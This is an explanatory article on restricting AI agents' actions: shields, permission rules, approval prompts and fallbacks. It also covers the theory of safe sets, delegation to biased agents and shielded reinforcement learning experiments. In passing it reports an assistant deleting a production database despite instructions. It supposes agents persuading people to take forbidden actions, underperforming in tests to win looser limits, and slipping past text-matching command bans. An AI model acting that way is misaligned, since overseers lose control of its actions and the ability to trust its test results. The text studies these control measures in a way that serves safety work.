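# Restricted action spaces in safety-critical AI: predictability and unconventional recovery

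## What it means to restrict an agent's actions

Engineers who give an AI system a dangerous or expensive job often limit what it can do. A customer-service program may be able to issue refunds only up to a set amount, and a delivery robot may be allowed on the pavement but not the road. These limits make a system easier to test, but they depend on someone's forecast of the situations it will meet, and forecasts miss things. Restricting the system to fewer actions may make it safer, or it may remove the action that would have helped in an emergency nobody planned for.

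Most of the vocabulary for this question comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn by trial and error. An agent is a system that pursues a goal by repeatedly choosing an action and observing what follows. For example, an agent could be a robot that delivers lunches along city pavements and may only drive, stop or call for help. Its state is its situation at one moment, including where it is, how fast it is moving, how much charge it has and who is standing two metres ahead. Its policy is the rule, hand-written or learned, that picks an action for each state. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) uses the standard notation of s for a state, a for an action and π for a policy.

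The action space, A(s), is the set of actions the agent can take in state s. Besides its three permitted actions, the robot's wheels and motors would let it bump down a kerb, reverse into the road or shove a bin aside. A restriction is any mechanism outside the robot's judgment that removes, blocks or replaces some of the actions in A(s), leaving the robot with a smaller set. An off-list action is any action the restriction excludes.

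Such robots are in regular use in Seoul. Lee (2026) reports in *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help* that a fleet of more than 20 drives over 7,000 kilometres a month and covers 99.2 percent of that distance without human intervention. The remaining 0.8 percent is roughly 56 kilometres a month, so the design relies on people being available to help.

### Five kinds of restriction

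The bluntest way to restrict an agent is to fix the list of actions in advance, with no means for the agent to request anything else. For software that repairs computer networks, *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) puts this step at the start of any safe design, with engineers first deciding whether to allow actions such as restarting a server, shifting traffic or changing a setting. The 35 participants in *The Perils of Agency* (2026) all build agent products, but only 8 limited which tools their agents could reach or how the agents could use them, while 14 had checks on whether the agent had completed its task correctly.

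A shield, which control engineers call a safety filter, is a runtime module between the policy and the motors. It checks each proposed action against the current state and blocks or replaces the action if it could lead to an unsafe state. For example, it allows "drive forward" on an empty pavement but blocks it at a kerb when a bus is coming. The check relies on a safe set, meaning the states from which some sequence of allowed actions avoids failure indefinitely. Engineers can sometimes prove that such a set is correct, but only for their model of the world. A shield makes a false block when it stops a harmless or helpful action, and a missed block when it lets a harmful one through. Both terms also apply to every other kind of restriction.

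The usual way to restrict a software agent is a permission policy, a set of rules about which tools, files, networks and accounts it may use. The guiding principle is least privilege, which means that a program should have only the permissions its task needs. *Agent Safety is a Box* (Brooker, 2026) gives the example of a rule that lets a refund agent call the refund tool only for amounts under 500. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, lets users set allow, ask and deny rules. Denying a whole tool removes it from the model's view, which amounts to giving the model a fixed list of tools. Denying a pattern leaves the tool visible but blocks matching calls when the model attempts them. The program checks deny rules first, then ask, then allow, and applies the first match, so a broad ban on cloud commands also blocks a harmless command that only lists files, even if a narrower rule allows it.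 For the same reason, an allow rule can't create an emergency exception to a ban, and someone has to change the ban itself.

An approval prompt keeps the action available but makes a person confirm it first. Claude Code's prompt shows the command the agent is about to run, with a short description, and the user can approve it once, approve it and skip future prompts for similar commands, or refuse. In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI paper from late 2023, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues warned that the person needs enough context to understand the consequences, and that someone who faces many prompts must answer each one quickly and can end up approving them without real review. Approval prompts also work only when there is time to answer them.

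The fallback is the pre-set behaviour that takes over when a restriction blocks the agent's action or the agent cannot continue. The robot's fallback is to brake to a stop. Fallbacks for office software can take more thought. Shavit and colleagues describe an agent that shuts down after sending two of five meeting invitations, and suggest that it should have prepared a script in advance to warn the two invitees. People can also be the fallback. If a lender's chatbots fail 1 percent of the time, a small staff can handle those cases, but the same staff cannot cope if all the chatbots fail at once. Some designs add intermediate steps before a full stop. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) recommends that an agent switch from acting to assisting or asking when its confidence is low or the risk is high.

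A real robot would probably have several of these restrictions at once: a short list of manoeuvres, a shield that detects kerbs, a prompt before it crosses a road, and a stop if all else fails. In an emergency, they differ in when somebody exercised judgment. The list, the permission policy and the fallback apply decisions that people made before deployment. A shield responds to the current situation, but only to the features its model includes. Only the approval prompt brings in a new human decision, and the robot has to wait for it.

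### Enforced limits and instructions

An instruction differs from a restriction because the agent can still take the forbidden action. If a developer writes "never delete the live database" into an agent's prompt, the text that sets out its task, the agent will probably comply, but not certainly. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, cite an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. Anthropic explains in its guidance for Claude Code that instructions shape what the model tries to do, while the program around the model determines what runs.

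Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, wants the controlling layer to be outside the agent and deterministic, so that the same request always gets the same answer. A layer can have one of these properties without the other. In one of Claude Code's modes, for example, a classifier (a program that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable) reviews actions in place of the user. This check is outside the agent, but it is still a judgment that can be wrong.

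Enforcement also has gaps. Claude Code's rules for typed commands match text, so a ban on "git push", which publishes code, does not catch the same command with an extra option in the middle. Anthropic warns users against treating such a rule as a security boundary and directs them instead to a sandbox, a sealed-off environment that limits file and network access however the agent words its command. An agent could also reach a forbidden result by permitted means if designers have not traced which actions lead to it. Shavit and colleagues imagine an agent that is allowed to send email and uses it to persuade a person to take the disallowed action.

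### Predictability and safety

For a restricted agent, predictability means that people know what the agent can do before they deploy it, and can test it. A short list of actions makes testing much easier. Ten successive choices among three actions make 59,049 possible sequences, which a simulator can run through, whereas ten choices among thirty actions make about 590 trillion. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) calls an agent weakly predictable in a new environment if observers can guarantee at least one decision it will not take, and strongly predictable if they can rule out all decisions but one. The paper tries to infer such guarantees from an agent's past behaviour. A restriction that holds makes an agent weakly predictable by construction, because observers already know which actions it cannot take.

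Researchers also use "predictability" in other ways. Rabanser and colleagues use it to describe whether an agent's stated confidence matches its success. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) concerns how far people can anticipate outcomes such as performance and safety. Its example is six self-driving systems that have the same average score, 62.5 percent, but fail in different patterns across winding and foggy roads. An operator can keep cars that fail only in fog in the depot on foggy days, but has no similar way to avoid failures that happen at random.

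Predictability is different from safety, which concerns how much harm results. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) observes that a failure can itself be predictable. A robot that stops whenever something goes wrong is highly predictable, but whether stopping is safe depends on where it stops. In January 2026, a delivery robot sat motionless on railway tracks in Miami until a train destroyed it. A witness in FOX 7 Austin's *Caught on camera* (2026) said it had been there for about 15 minutes. Nobody was hurt. The OECD's incident entry, *Autonomous Delivery Robot Destroyed by Train After Malfunction in Miami* (2026), attributes the stop to a hardware failure, so no restriction was to blame, but the incident shows that standing still is not always harmless.

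### The case for tight limits and the case for latitude

The case for tight limits starts from how little anyone can guarantee about a flexible agent. Shavit and colleagues point out that small error rates compound over long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99.9 percent of the time has a 63 percent chance of making at least one mistake in a thousand steps, if its errors are independent. A more serious problem is that the agent may misread the situation. A person driving from York to London decides the details nobody specified, and *The Safety of Autonomy* (2024) identifies the fundamental challenge for safety as handing those decisions to a machine that lacks the person's grasp of context. That grasp matters most in an emergency, so an emergency is the worst time for a machine to improvise. A hard limit holds whatever the agent has misunderstood. For example, if a shop enforces Brooker's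 other refund rule, that no refund may exceed the purchase price and no order may receive more than one, it can't refund more than its total sales, even if a fraudster's message deceives the agent.

The case for latitude is that designers write their lists before the emergency happens. "There are millions of things that can go wrong and will go wrong," Vijay Kumar, dean of engineering at the University of Pennsylvania, says in GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say*, an article about two delivery robots that ran into bus shelters. A novel emergency is a dangerous situation that the designers of the restriction did not model. They therefore did not test for it either, so a restriction can pass every test and still forbid the only way out. Getting out may require an unconventional recovery, an action that neither the designers nor the written procedure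 provided for, such as rolling off the railway tracks into a flower bed. Brooker himself grants that people want agents because fixed workflows get stuck on a single unexpected exception. Shavit and colleagues, who call the off switch a critical backstop, accept that shutting down even a malfunctioning agent may do more harm than good while it is helping in a life-threatening emergency.

Much of the disagreement is about whether doing nothing is safe. When a refund program stalls, a customer waits, and in settings like that Brooker's argument for tight limits is very hard to refute. But a robot that stalls on a railway line can cause an accident by stopping, so defending tight limits there also requires evidence that the agent would have done worse than the fallback if left free.

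### Four outcomes

Settling that takes a count of four different outcomes, two of them good and two bad.

| Outcome | With the delivery robot | What the records tend to hold |
|---|---|---|
| A restriction prevents harm | The shield stops the robot at a kerb as a bus passes | A blocked action in a log, with no proof that a collision would have followed |
| A restriction causes harm | A ban on leaving the pavement keeps the robot in the path of a skidding car | A damage report, seldom with any mention of the escape that the ban excluded |
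| An off-list action saves | An operator lifts the ban and the robot rolls clear of the tracks | Often nothing, because no accident happened |
| An off-list action harms | The robot enters the road to get round a bin and a cyclist crashes | An accident report, perhaps a lawsuit |

Real cases are less clear-cut. In Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (2025), the robot's maker, Serve Robotics, explained that a safety system meant to predict pedestrians' intentions and give way had instead made the robot impede the man. The robot then came to a full stop, which the company called its "fail-safe state" in a statement quoted in Futurism's *Protect and Swerve*. By the company's account, one safety mechanism caused the problem and another ended it, but the man remembered the robot blocking him wherever he moved.

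Each row of the table compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise, and no single kind of evidence supplies that comparison for all four rows. A proof covers only the situations in the designers' model, which by definition leaves out novel emergencies. Experimenters can run the same emergency with and without a restriction, but they have to think of the emergency first. Logs of everyday use contain many routine decisions and hardly any crises. Accident investigators start from a loss or a near miss, so they rarely see the harm that a restriction prevented. Standard safety scores also leave out the comparison. Rabanser and colleagues compute safety as one minus the product of the probability of a violation and its average severity, and they give even the mildest violation a severity of 0.25. An agent that broke a rule and averted a disaster would therefore score lower than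 one that kept every rule and let the disaster happen, which would score a perfect 1.

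## What theory says about removing actions

A mathematical model can compare how the same agent handles the same emergency with and without a restriction, a comparison that accident reports never provide. The model is usually a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, and a probability P(s′ | s, a) that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. Models of learning agents add a reward for each step and a discount factor, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

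*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) defines a shield as a map from each state to a set of allowed actions. The shield changes the agent's choice only if it is outside that set. A fixed list of actions is a shield that allows the same actions in every state.

Choosing these sets takes more than listing failures, because some states make a failure unavoidable before it happens. A robot rolling at full speed towards a bus one metre away has not crashed yet, but it will. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines the safe set, Ω*, as the largest set of states that contains no failures and in which the agent always has at least one action certain to keep it inside the set. An action is safe in a given state only if every state it might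 lead to, however unlikely, is also in Ω*.

### Why removing actions cannot enlarge the safe set

If the model has finitely many states, a designer can find the safe set by elimination. The designer lists every state that is not a failure, then removes each state that has no action guaranteed to lead to a state still on the list. Each removal may leave other states without such an action, so the designer repeats this step until nothing changes.

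With fewer actions, the same procedure still keeps a state in each round if at least one action works there. The shorter list has no working action that the longer list lacks, so the restricted agent keeps the same states as the free agent, or fewer of them, in each round and in the final result. The two safe sets are equal if the removed actions were never the only way to stay safe.

The argument also applies to probabilities. In *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026) calculate the best achievable chance of staying safe for a given number of steps, working backwards from the last step and taking the maximum over the available actions at each state. Suppose a car is skidding towards the delivery robot, which has a 90 percent chance of surviving if it stops, 97 percent if it rolls into a flower bed and 60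 percent if it drives on. The maximum is 97 percent. Forbidding the robot to drive on doesn't change the maximum, but forbidding it to enter flower beds lowers the maximum to 90 percent. No ban can raise the maximum, because a ban only removes actions from the comparison.

The maximum describes an agent that always picks the best action, so a restriction can still help an agent that sometimes chooses worse ones. Suppose the robot's learned policy chooses the flower bed half the time and drives on the other half. Its chance of surviving is then 78.5 percent. A shield that allows only stopping raises that chance to 90 percent, even though it lowers the best chance the robot could achieve.

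Oh and colleagues prove more generally that if a shield passes only safe actions, an agent that starts in the safe set Ω* stays there under any policy, including the nearly random ones that a learning program tries early in training. Every action the shield passes leads to a state in Ω*, so the agent is still there after one step, and the same reasoning applies to each later step. The theorem also assumes that the transition probabilities never change and that a perfect shield exists. The last assumption is hard to meet, because the standard exact method of computing such a shield becomes impractical beyond about six continuous state variables, and the simulated robot car in their experiments had more than 40.

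### The least restrictive shield

A shield that allowed only stopping would keep a delivery robot safe on most pavements, but the robot could not deliver anything. Designers therefore look for the least restrictive shield, which blocks an action only if it could take the agent out of the safe set. This shield does not shrink the safe set, because every state in Ω* keeps at least one action that stays inside. Oh and colleagues also prove that an agent trained to its best under such a shield earns as much reward in the long run as the best policy that never fails. Within the model, tight limits do not conflict with latitude, because the shield blocks only actions that a perfectly informed and careful agent would refuse anyway.

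Control engineers build shields from a value function, which is positive inside the safe set and falls to zero at its edge. In the version in *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (2026), the ordinary controller is unrestricted while the value is positive, and the safest available control takes over when it reaches zero. *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2023) describes one drawback, jittery control that jumps to the limits of what the machine can do. Another is that the shield waits until the last moment that is safe according to the model, so it acts too late if the model even slightly overestimates how long the system will stay safe.

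Designers rarely know the transition probabilities exactly, so they have to decide how the shield should handle the uncertainty. Brorholt and colleagues give the example of an action that has somewhere between a 10 and a 30 percent chance of leading to an unsafe state, when the application tolerates 20 percent. A robust shield blocks the action because the risk could be as high as 30 percent, while an optimistic shield allows it because the risk could be as low as 10. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) take the robust approach and prove that their shield allows every policy that is safe under the worst case in its model, and no others. That is a strong result, but the worst case depends on the data. With few observations, the probability ranges are wide and the shield blocks a lot, and with very few, no shield can reach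 the required safety level.

None of this covers an agent that is already outside the modelled safe set, as it may be in a novel emergency. Oh and colleagues define their perfect shield only for states inside Ω*. Brorholt and colleagues do cover states in which no action is safe enough. Their shield then allows the safest available action and any others within a small margin of it. This is sensible, but the shield ranks the actions using the same model that failed to account for the emergency.

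### Measuring how restrictive a shield is

Exact safe sets are so hard to compute that working shields approximate them, and therefore sometimes block safe actions. Park, Sung and Ahn (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee*, limit how often this can happen, in a particular sense. When the controller proposes an action, their filter predicts the resulting state and simulates N random sequences of further control inputs from there. If at least one sequence avoids a collision up to a fixed time horizon, the filter allows the action and stores the best sequence as a backup. If all N fail, it overrides the controller and uses the backup from the previous step.

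Park and colleagues call a filter ε-restrictive if, whenever it overrides the agent, the probability of drawing a safe sequence was at most ε. An ε of zero would be the least restrictive case. They prove that the filter achieves this with confidence 1 − β if

N ≥ (2/ε) × (ln(1/β) + 1).

For ε = 0.1 and β = 10⁻¹⁶, that means 757 sequences. If more than one sequence in ten were safe, 757 independent draws would almost certainly include a safe one.

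The safety half of the guarantee depends on several assumptions. The filter needs an exact model of how the vehicle responds to its controls, and that response must not be random. The sampled sequences must all end in a condition that the vehicle can hold safely forever, such as standing still. The first step must not require the filter to intervene, because it has no backup yet. If the backup is to brake, the time horizon must be longer than the vehicle takes to stop.

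For unconventional recovery, the more important limit of ε is that the probability is relative to the distribution from which the filter draws its sequences. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is therefore not an absolute measure of restrictiveness. A filter that draws only braking sequences, for example, can override the agent when a swerve is the only way out and still satisfy ε = 0.01. The choice of distribution also mattered in one of their simulations, where a filter with a narrower distribution left a robot stuck among obstacles that their own filter steered it around.

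### A car on a wet road

A simple model of a car shows how a correct proof and a missing action can combine to cause a crash. The car travels at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a crate in its lane. It can brake in a straight line, which takes a distance of v²/2a, where v is its speed and a is its deceleration. It can also keep its speed and move 2 metres sideways, which takes a distance of v × √(2d/a), where d is the sideways distance and a is now the sideways acceleration. The model ignores reaction time and assumes the car clears the crate once it has moved 2 metres sideways.

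| Road | Braking | Sideways acceleration | Distance to stop | Distance to sidestep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 8 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 25 m | 16.3 m |
| Wet | 4 m/s² | 3 m/s² | 50 m | 23.1 m |

Suppose the designers build a shield for dry roads and allow it only to brake. It lets the car drive at full speed until the crate is 25 metres away. On a dry road the car then stops just in time, so the shield passes every dry-road test. On a wet road the car needs 50 metres to stop, so after 25 metres of braking it hits the crate at about 14 metres per second, or 51 km/h. A sidestep from the same point would have cleared the crate by almost 2 metres, although the car would still be drifting sideways and need room to straighten up.

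Removing steering shrinks the safe set by 8.7 metres on the dry road and 26.9 metres on the wet one. The designers who looked only at dry roads underestimated this loss by a factor of three. The loss also depends on speed, because stopping distance grows with the square of speed, while sidestepping distance grows only in proportion to it. In this model, braking takes less distance than sidestepping on a dry road below about 13 metres per second, so a slow vehicle such as a delivery robot would lose much less from a brake-only rule.

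Better modelling could fix part of the problem. A shield that detected the rain would start braking at 50 metres and would not need the sidestep. But if the crate drops from a bridge 25 metres ahead, only the sidestep avoids a collision, even if the shield has detected the rain.

The better choice changes if a cyclist is in the next lane, hidden behind a parked van. The sidestep would then avoid the crate but hit the cyclist at 20 metres per second, so braking into the crate is much better. If hitting the cyclist is 50 times as bad as hitting the crate, the sidestep is worth taking only when the chance of a hidden cyclist is below 2 percent. On the wet road, with the crate 25 metres away, the car has only about a tenth of a second to estimate that chance before it is too late to sidestep. Designers who adopt a brake-only rule make that judgment in advance, and the rule may well be right for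 a street with many cyclists.

### Ashby's law of requisite variety

People who favour latitude sometimes appeal to a much older and more general result. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, was one of the founders of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, argued that only variety can destroy variety. A regulator, meaning anything that tries to keep a system near its goal, needs enough different responses to match the different disturbances it faces. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the law as

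V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K.

V is variety, which Ashby measured as the number of distinguishable possibilities or the base-2 logarithm of that number. E is the set of outcomes, D the disturbances, R the regulator's responses, and K the variety that the system absorbs passively, which engineers call buffering. Suppose there are 16 kinds of disturbance, four responses and no buffering. On the logarithmic scale, the variety of outcomes is at least 4 − 2 = 2, which means at least four different outcomes. This is because the regulator has to give the same response to at least four of the disturbances, and the law rests on the assumption that different disturbances met with the same response lead to different outcomes.

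The buffering term explains why stopping usually works so well for delivery robots. A robot stopped on a wide pavement needs no separate response to rain, dogs or most pedestrians, because the pavement buffers it against them. A robot stopped on a railway line has no such buffer against a train. Heylighen and Joslyn point out on their Principia Cybernetica page that buffering makes a popular, stronger version of the law false. That version holds that a regulator always needs at least as much variety as its disturbances. Their counterexample is a bacterium that can only increase or decrease its random movements, yet still finds food and avoids poison in a complex environment.

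They nevertheless conclude that, since the possible disturbances are unlimited, people should always try to maximise a system's internal variety, which does not follow from the inequality. The law sets a minimum on the variety of outcomes, and extra actions lower that minimum without ensuring that the regulator reaches it. A horn adds as much variety to the car's actions as a sidestep does, but it does not help the car avoid a crate. The law also does not account for a regulator picking the wrong response, as the car does when it swerves into the cyclist. It does establish that a short list of responses will fail if the disturbances are varied enough, unless something else absorbs them. Whether a longer list would do better depends on the agent.

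### Delegating to a biased agent

Economists have studied that dependence since the 1970s under the name of delegation. A principal, such as a company's owner, hands a decision to an agent who knows more but wants something slightly different. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) analyses a version in which the principal cannot pay the agent according to the result and can only commit to a set of permitted decisions, from which the agent picks the one he likes best. The permitted set is a restricted action space, and *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) applies the same model to AI agents. It suggests that an upper limit on decisions could represent a cap on spending, tool use or authorisation.

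In the standard example, the right decision, θ, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the agent sees it. The principal's loss is (a − θ)², the squared distance between the actual decision a and the right one. The agent prefers θ + b, where b is a fixed upward bias of less than 1/2. For example, an AI purchasing agent might know exactly how much stock a shop needs and always want to order a bit more. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) recounts Bengt Holmström's 1977 result that the principal does best in this setting by allowing every decision up to a cap of 1 − b.

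If b = 0.2, the cap is 0.8. When θ is below 0.6, which happens 60 percent of the time, the agent gets the decision he wants and overshoots by 0.2, for a loss of 0.04. When θ is above 0.6, the cap holds the decision at 0.8, which is the midpoint of the remaining range and therefore the best single guess for θ. The average loss there is about 0.013. The expected loss is 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.013, or about 0.029. It would be 0.040 without a cap, and 0.083 if the principal fixed the decision at 0.5 herself.

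The cap does better than both free choice and a fixed decision, but it removes only about a quarter of the loss from free choice. This reduction shrinks with the bias, to less than 7 percent when b = 0.05. When b reaches 1/2, the capped agent does no better than the fixed decision, so delegating has no benefit. Uncertainty about the agent's bias calls for a tighter cap. Bergemann and colleagues find that, under some conditions, the best cap is 1 minus the square root of the average squared bias. If the bias averages 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the best cap is about 0.78, compared with 0.8 when the bias is known to be 0.2.

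This assumes that θ stays between 0 and 1. Suppose an occasional emergency calls for a decision of 2, which the principal never considered. The capped agent can go no higher than 0.8 and loses 1.44, whereas a free agent chooses 2.2 and loses the usual 0.04. Because the agent's bias is small, the cap's advantage on ordinary days is only about 0.011, so the free agent does better on average if such emergencies happen more than about once in 130 decisions.

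In later work, Alonso and Matouschek find that a continuous range is the best restriction if the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's, but it need not be otherwise. Ball and Gao consider an agent who has to make an effort to learn θ, and who has little reason to do so if he has little control over the decision. Similarly, an AI agent whose only permitted response is to stop might gain little from examining its surroundings carefully, if its training rewards it only for results.

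Conditional limits create other difficulties. Bergemann and colleagues consider caps that depend on how capable an agent appears in tests. If more capable agents are also more biased, testing doesn't help the designer, because a capable agent can underperform to get the looser cap. *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (2026) contains a related theorem about agents that act on what their users report. Any guardrail that blocks the best action for an honest user but allows it under a different report gives users a reason to lie. For example, if a robot can enter the road only when its operator declares an emergency, an operator who is late with a delivery has a reason to declare one.

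### A break-even rule

Whether to restrict an agent depends on expected losses. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) analyses delegation in these terms and shows that a misaligned but capable agent can be a better choice than a perfectly aligned one with limited reach. A similar calculation gives a rough rule for restrictions.

Consider one use of the agent, such as one delivery. Let n be the chance of a novel emergency that no allowed action survives. If the agent is free to improvise, it succeeds with probability s and avoids a loss of L, so its freedom is worth n × s × L per use. The rest of the time, with probability 1 − n, conditions are ordinary. A free agent then has a chance h of taking a harmful off-list action, at a cost of H. This includes false alarms, in which the agent mistakes an ordinary situation for an emergency. The restriction prevents that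 harm, so it pays when

(1 − n)hH > nsL.

Suppose such an emergency occurs once in 10,000 uses, improvisation works half the time and avoids a loss of 1,000 when it does, and a harmful off-list action causes a loss of 20. The right-hand side is 0.0001 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 0.05. If the agent takes a harmful off-list action once in 1,000 ordinary uses, the left-hand side is about 0.02, so the restriction increases expected loss. If it does so once in 200 uses, the left-hand side is about 0.10, so the restriction reduces expected loss. The two sides are equal at about one harmful action in 400 uses.

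These figures leave out the harm that a failed improvisation can do, like hitting the cyclist. Let F be the extra damage when the attempt fails, on top of the loss that the emergency would have caused anyway. The rule becomes

(1 − n)hH > n[sL − (1 − s)F].

With the same figures and h at 1 in 1,000, the restriction becomes worthwhile once F exceeds about 600. If F is 1,000, an agent that succeeds half the time does as much damage as good in emergencies, so its freedom has no net value even if it never misbehaves on ordinary days. The rule also omits the value of harmless actions that the restriction blocks on ordinary days, such as a detour over the grass that would have saved five minutes. Where such actions are common, their value belongs on the right-hand side too.

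Designers can apply the rule to one action at a time. Letting a delivery robot roll onto a flower bed risks some flowers, so H is small, and the same move could save the robot from a train or a skidding car. Driving into the road can also save the robot, but H then includes injuries to other people. The rule could easily favour allowing the flower bed and banning the road. The case for allowing an action is stronger for a more capable agent if that agent makes fewer harmful choices and improvises better, although an agent can improve at one without the other.

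Some of these quantities are much easier to measure than others. Everyday use gives a fair estimate of h, provided that somebody checks which off-list actions would have done harm. As a rule of thumb, 3,000 uses without a harmful action give 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. H consists mostly of repair bills and compensation. L is harder to estimate, especially when lives are at stake and somebody has to weigh them against minor losses such as late lunches. Experimenters can estimate s and F, but only in emergencies they thought of, and an agent may do better or worse in others.

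The hardest quantity to estimate is n. It covers only emergencies that the designers failed to foresee and that no allowed action would have resolved, which investigators can establish only afterwards, if at all. Even with perfect records, an operator would need about 100,000 uses to see ten events that occur once in 10,000. Yet whether the restriction is worthwhile depends heavily on n. In the original example, before adding F, the restriction is worthwhile at both values of h if n is 1 in 100,000, and at neither if n is 1 in 1,000.

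## Experiments with shielded learning agents

A reinforcement learning program starts with a nearly random policy and, over thousands or millions of attempts, shifts it towards the actions that earned more reward. This is a safety problem because the program learns which actions do harm by taking them.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) brought shields to reinforcement learning, according to Goodall's *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026). The 2018 shield enforced rules written in formal logic for systems with discrete states, and interfered only when an action would have broken a rule. Designers had to supply a model of everything relevant to safety. Later researchers replaced absolute bans with limits on probability, and extended shields to continuous motion, groups of agents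 and agents that see only part of their surroundings. Most of the recent experiments no longer require the designer to know in advance how the world behaves.

### Building and running a shield

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) sets out the standard procedure. Before training, the designer writes a model of the dangers, usually a Markov decision process that includes only the features that matter for safety. For a delivery robot, that model might include its position, its speed and nearby vehicles, but not the food it carries. The designer then states the safety requirement and the highest acceptable risk. One of the paper's code samples limits the chance of reaching an unsafe state within 15 steps to 5 percent.

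A program next computes the risk of every action in every state:

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × m(s′).

The sum covers every state s′ the action might lead to, and m(s′) is the lowest chance of failure that any policy could achieve from there. The calculation therefore assumes the agent will act as safely as possible after this action. Suppose any move on ice has a 10 percent chance of sliding the agent one tile towards a pit, and otherwise takes it to dry ground. On the tile beside the pit, the risk of moving is 0.1. One tile further out, the agent would have to slide twice to fall in, so the risk is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. A limit of 0.01 lets the agent walk on that tile, while a limit of 0.001 keeps it another tile away.

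At run time, the shield looks up each action's risk and blocks risky actions in one of two ways. Masking removes them before the agent chooses, but it works only with learning algorithms that accept a mask. Replacement lets the agent choose any action, then swaps a risky choice for a safe one, such as braking. It works with any learning algorithm but can bias learning, because the agent proposes one action and sees the result of another.

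When no action in a state is below the risk limit, Pranger and Könighofer's mask allows the least risky ones, much as Brorholt and colleagues' shield does. The mask still cannot allow an action that the model leaves out.

### What shields prevent, and what caution costs

Pranger and Könighofer tested their shields in MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds, and averaged the results of five training runs for each setting. In one world, the agent had to cross slippery tiles beside lava. With risk limits of 0.01 and 0.001, shielded agents earned high rewards early in training and rarely slid into the lava. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward too, but it slid into the lava throughout training. In another world, an opponent patrolled the grid and the shield had a risk limit of zero. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach its goal, while the unshielded one never learned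 to avoid being caught.

The conditions in these experiments are very favourable for a shield because the model of the dangers is exact. The software generates it directly from the definition of the game.

Brorholt and colleagues studied a harder problem, in which agents knew which states each action could lead to but not how likely each one was. A program estimated those probabilities from the agent's experience and rebuilt the shield every 1,000 episodes, where an episode is one attempt at the task. They repeated each experiment 100 times in five simulated environments. In most of the environments, agents with the learned shield committed about as many safety violations as agents with a shield built from the true probabilities.

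A cautious shield of this kind cannot distinguish an action known to be dangerous from one the agent has hardly tried, a weakness that matters for unconventional recovery. In an environment where an aircraft must avoid another plane, the agent found an imperfect route early. Because the agent had flown this route often, the estimates for it were precise, and the route appeared safer than the alternatives. The shield then restricted the agent to this route, even though a safer one may have existed. Brorholt and colleagues found that cautious shields did not always produce the safest final policies.

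Their remedy was to let the agent sometimes bypass the shield during training. In 5 percent of training steps, the agent took a random action from its full list, including actions the shield would have blocked. When they limited these random actions to the permitted ones, agents in two of the five environments failed to discover better routes. Bypassing the shield adds risk, since some of the random actions are dangerous.

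A shield can also miss a danger that is in its model if the danger is too many steps away. In one environment, the agent chose between two long roads, of which the more rewarding was also the riskier. Shields that looked 75 steps ahead or fewer let it take that road, and 40.1 percent of episodes ended unsafely. A shield that looked 100 steps ahead kept it on the safe road, for about half the reward. The trade was more gradual in an environment where the agent collected rewards near a gravity well:

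| Steps the shield looked ahead | Unsafe episodes | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 47.1% | 24.6 |
| 50 | 13.2% | 19.4 |
| 100 | 4.0% | 8.3 |
| 200 | 1.5% | 1.2 |

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested how much data a shield needs. They gave their program between 10 and 20,000 observations of each action in each state, in two versions of three environments, with three runs of each. Robust shields met the required safety level but, as expected, the agent earned poor rewards when data were scarce. In a slippery version of Pacman, the smallest samples were not enough to build a shield. Agents with shields built from a single best estimate of each probability often earned more, but frequently fell short of the required safety level unless the sample was large. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, too few to distinguish a failure rate of 1 percent from zero.

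The results with little data are the relevant ones for a novel emergency, because there won't be thousands of observations of a situation nobody foresaw. With so little data, a robust shield blocks the most actions and a best-estimate shield is least reliable.

### How the fallback limits ordinary actions

Exact safe sets are hard to compute, so robots' shields usually check only whether one particular fallback could still bring the robot to safety after the proposed action. If it could not, the shield blocks the action. The fallback therefore affects what the robot may do in normal operation as well as what happens in an emergency.

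Jung, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Model-based Model-free Diffusion for Planning with Constraints*, tested this by weakening the fallback without changing the robot's ordinary actions. A simulated robot had to reach a target in a maze without touching the walls. A learned planner proposed 32 moves at a time, and a safety filter checked them. The experimenters thickened the walls after the planner was trained, and only the filter accounted for the change.

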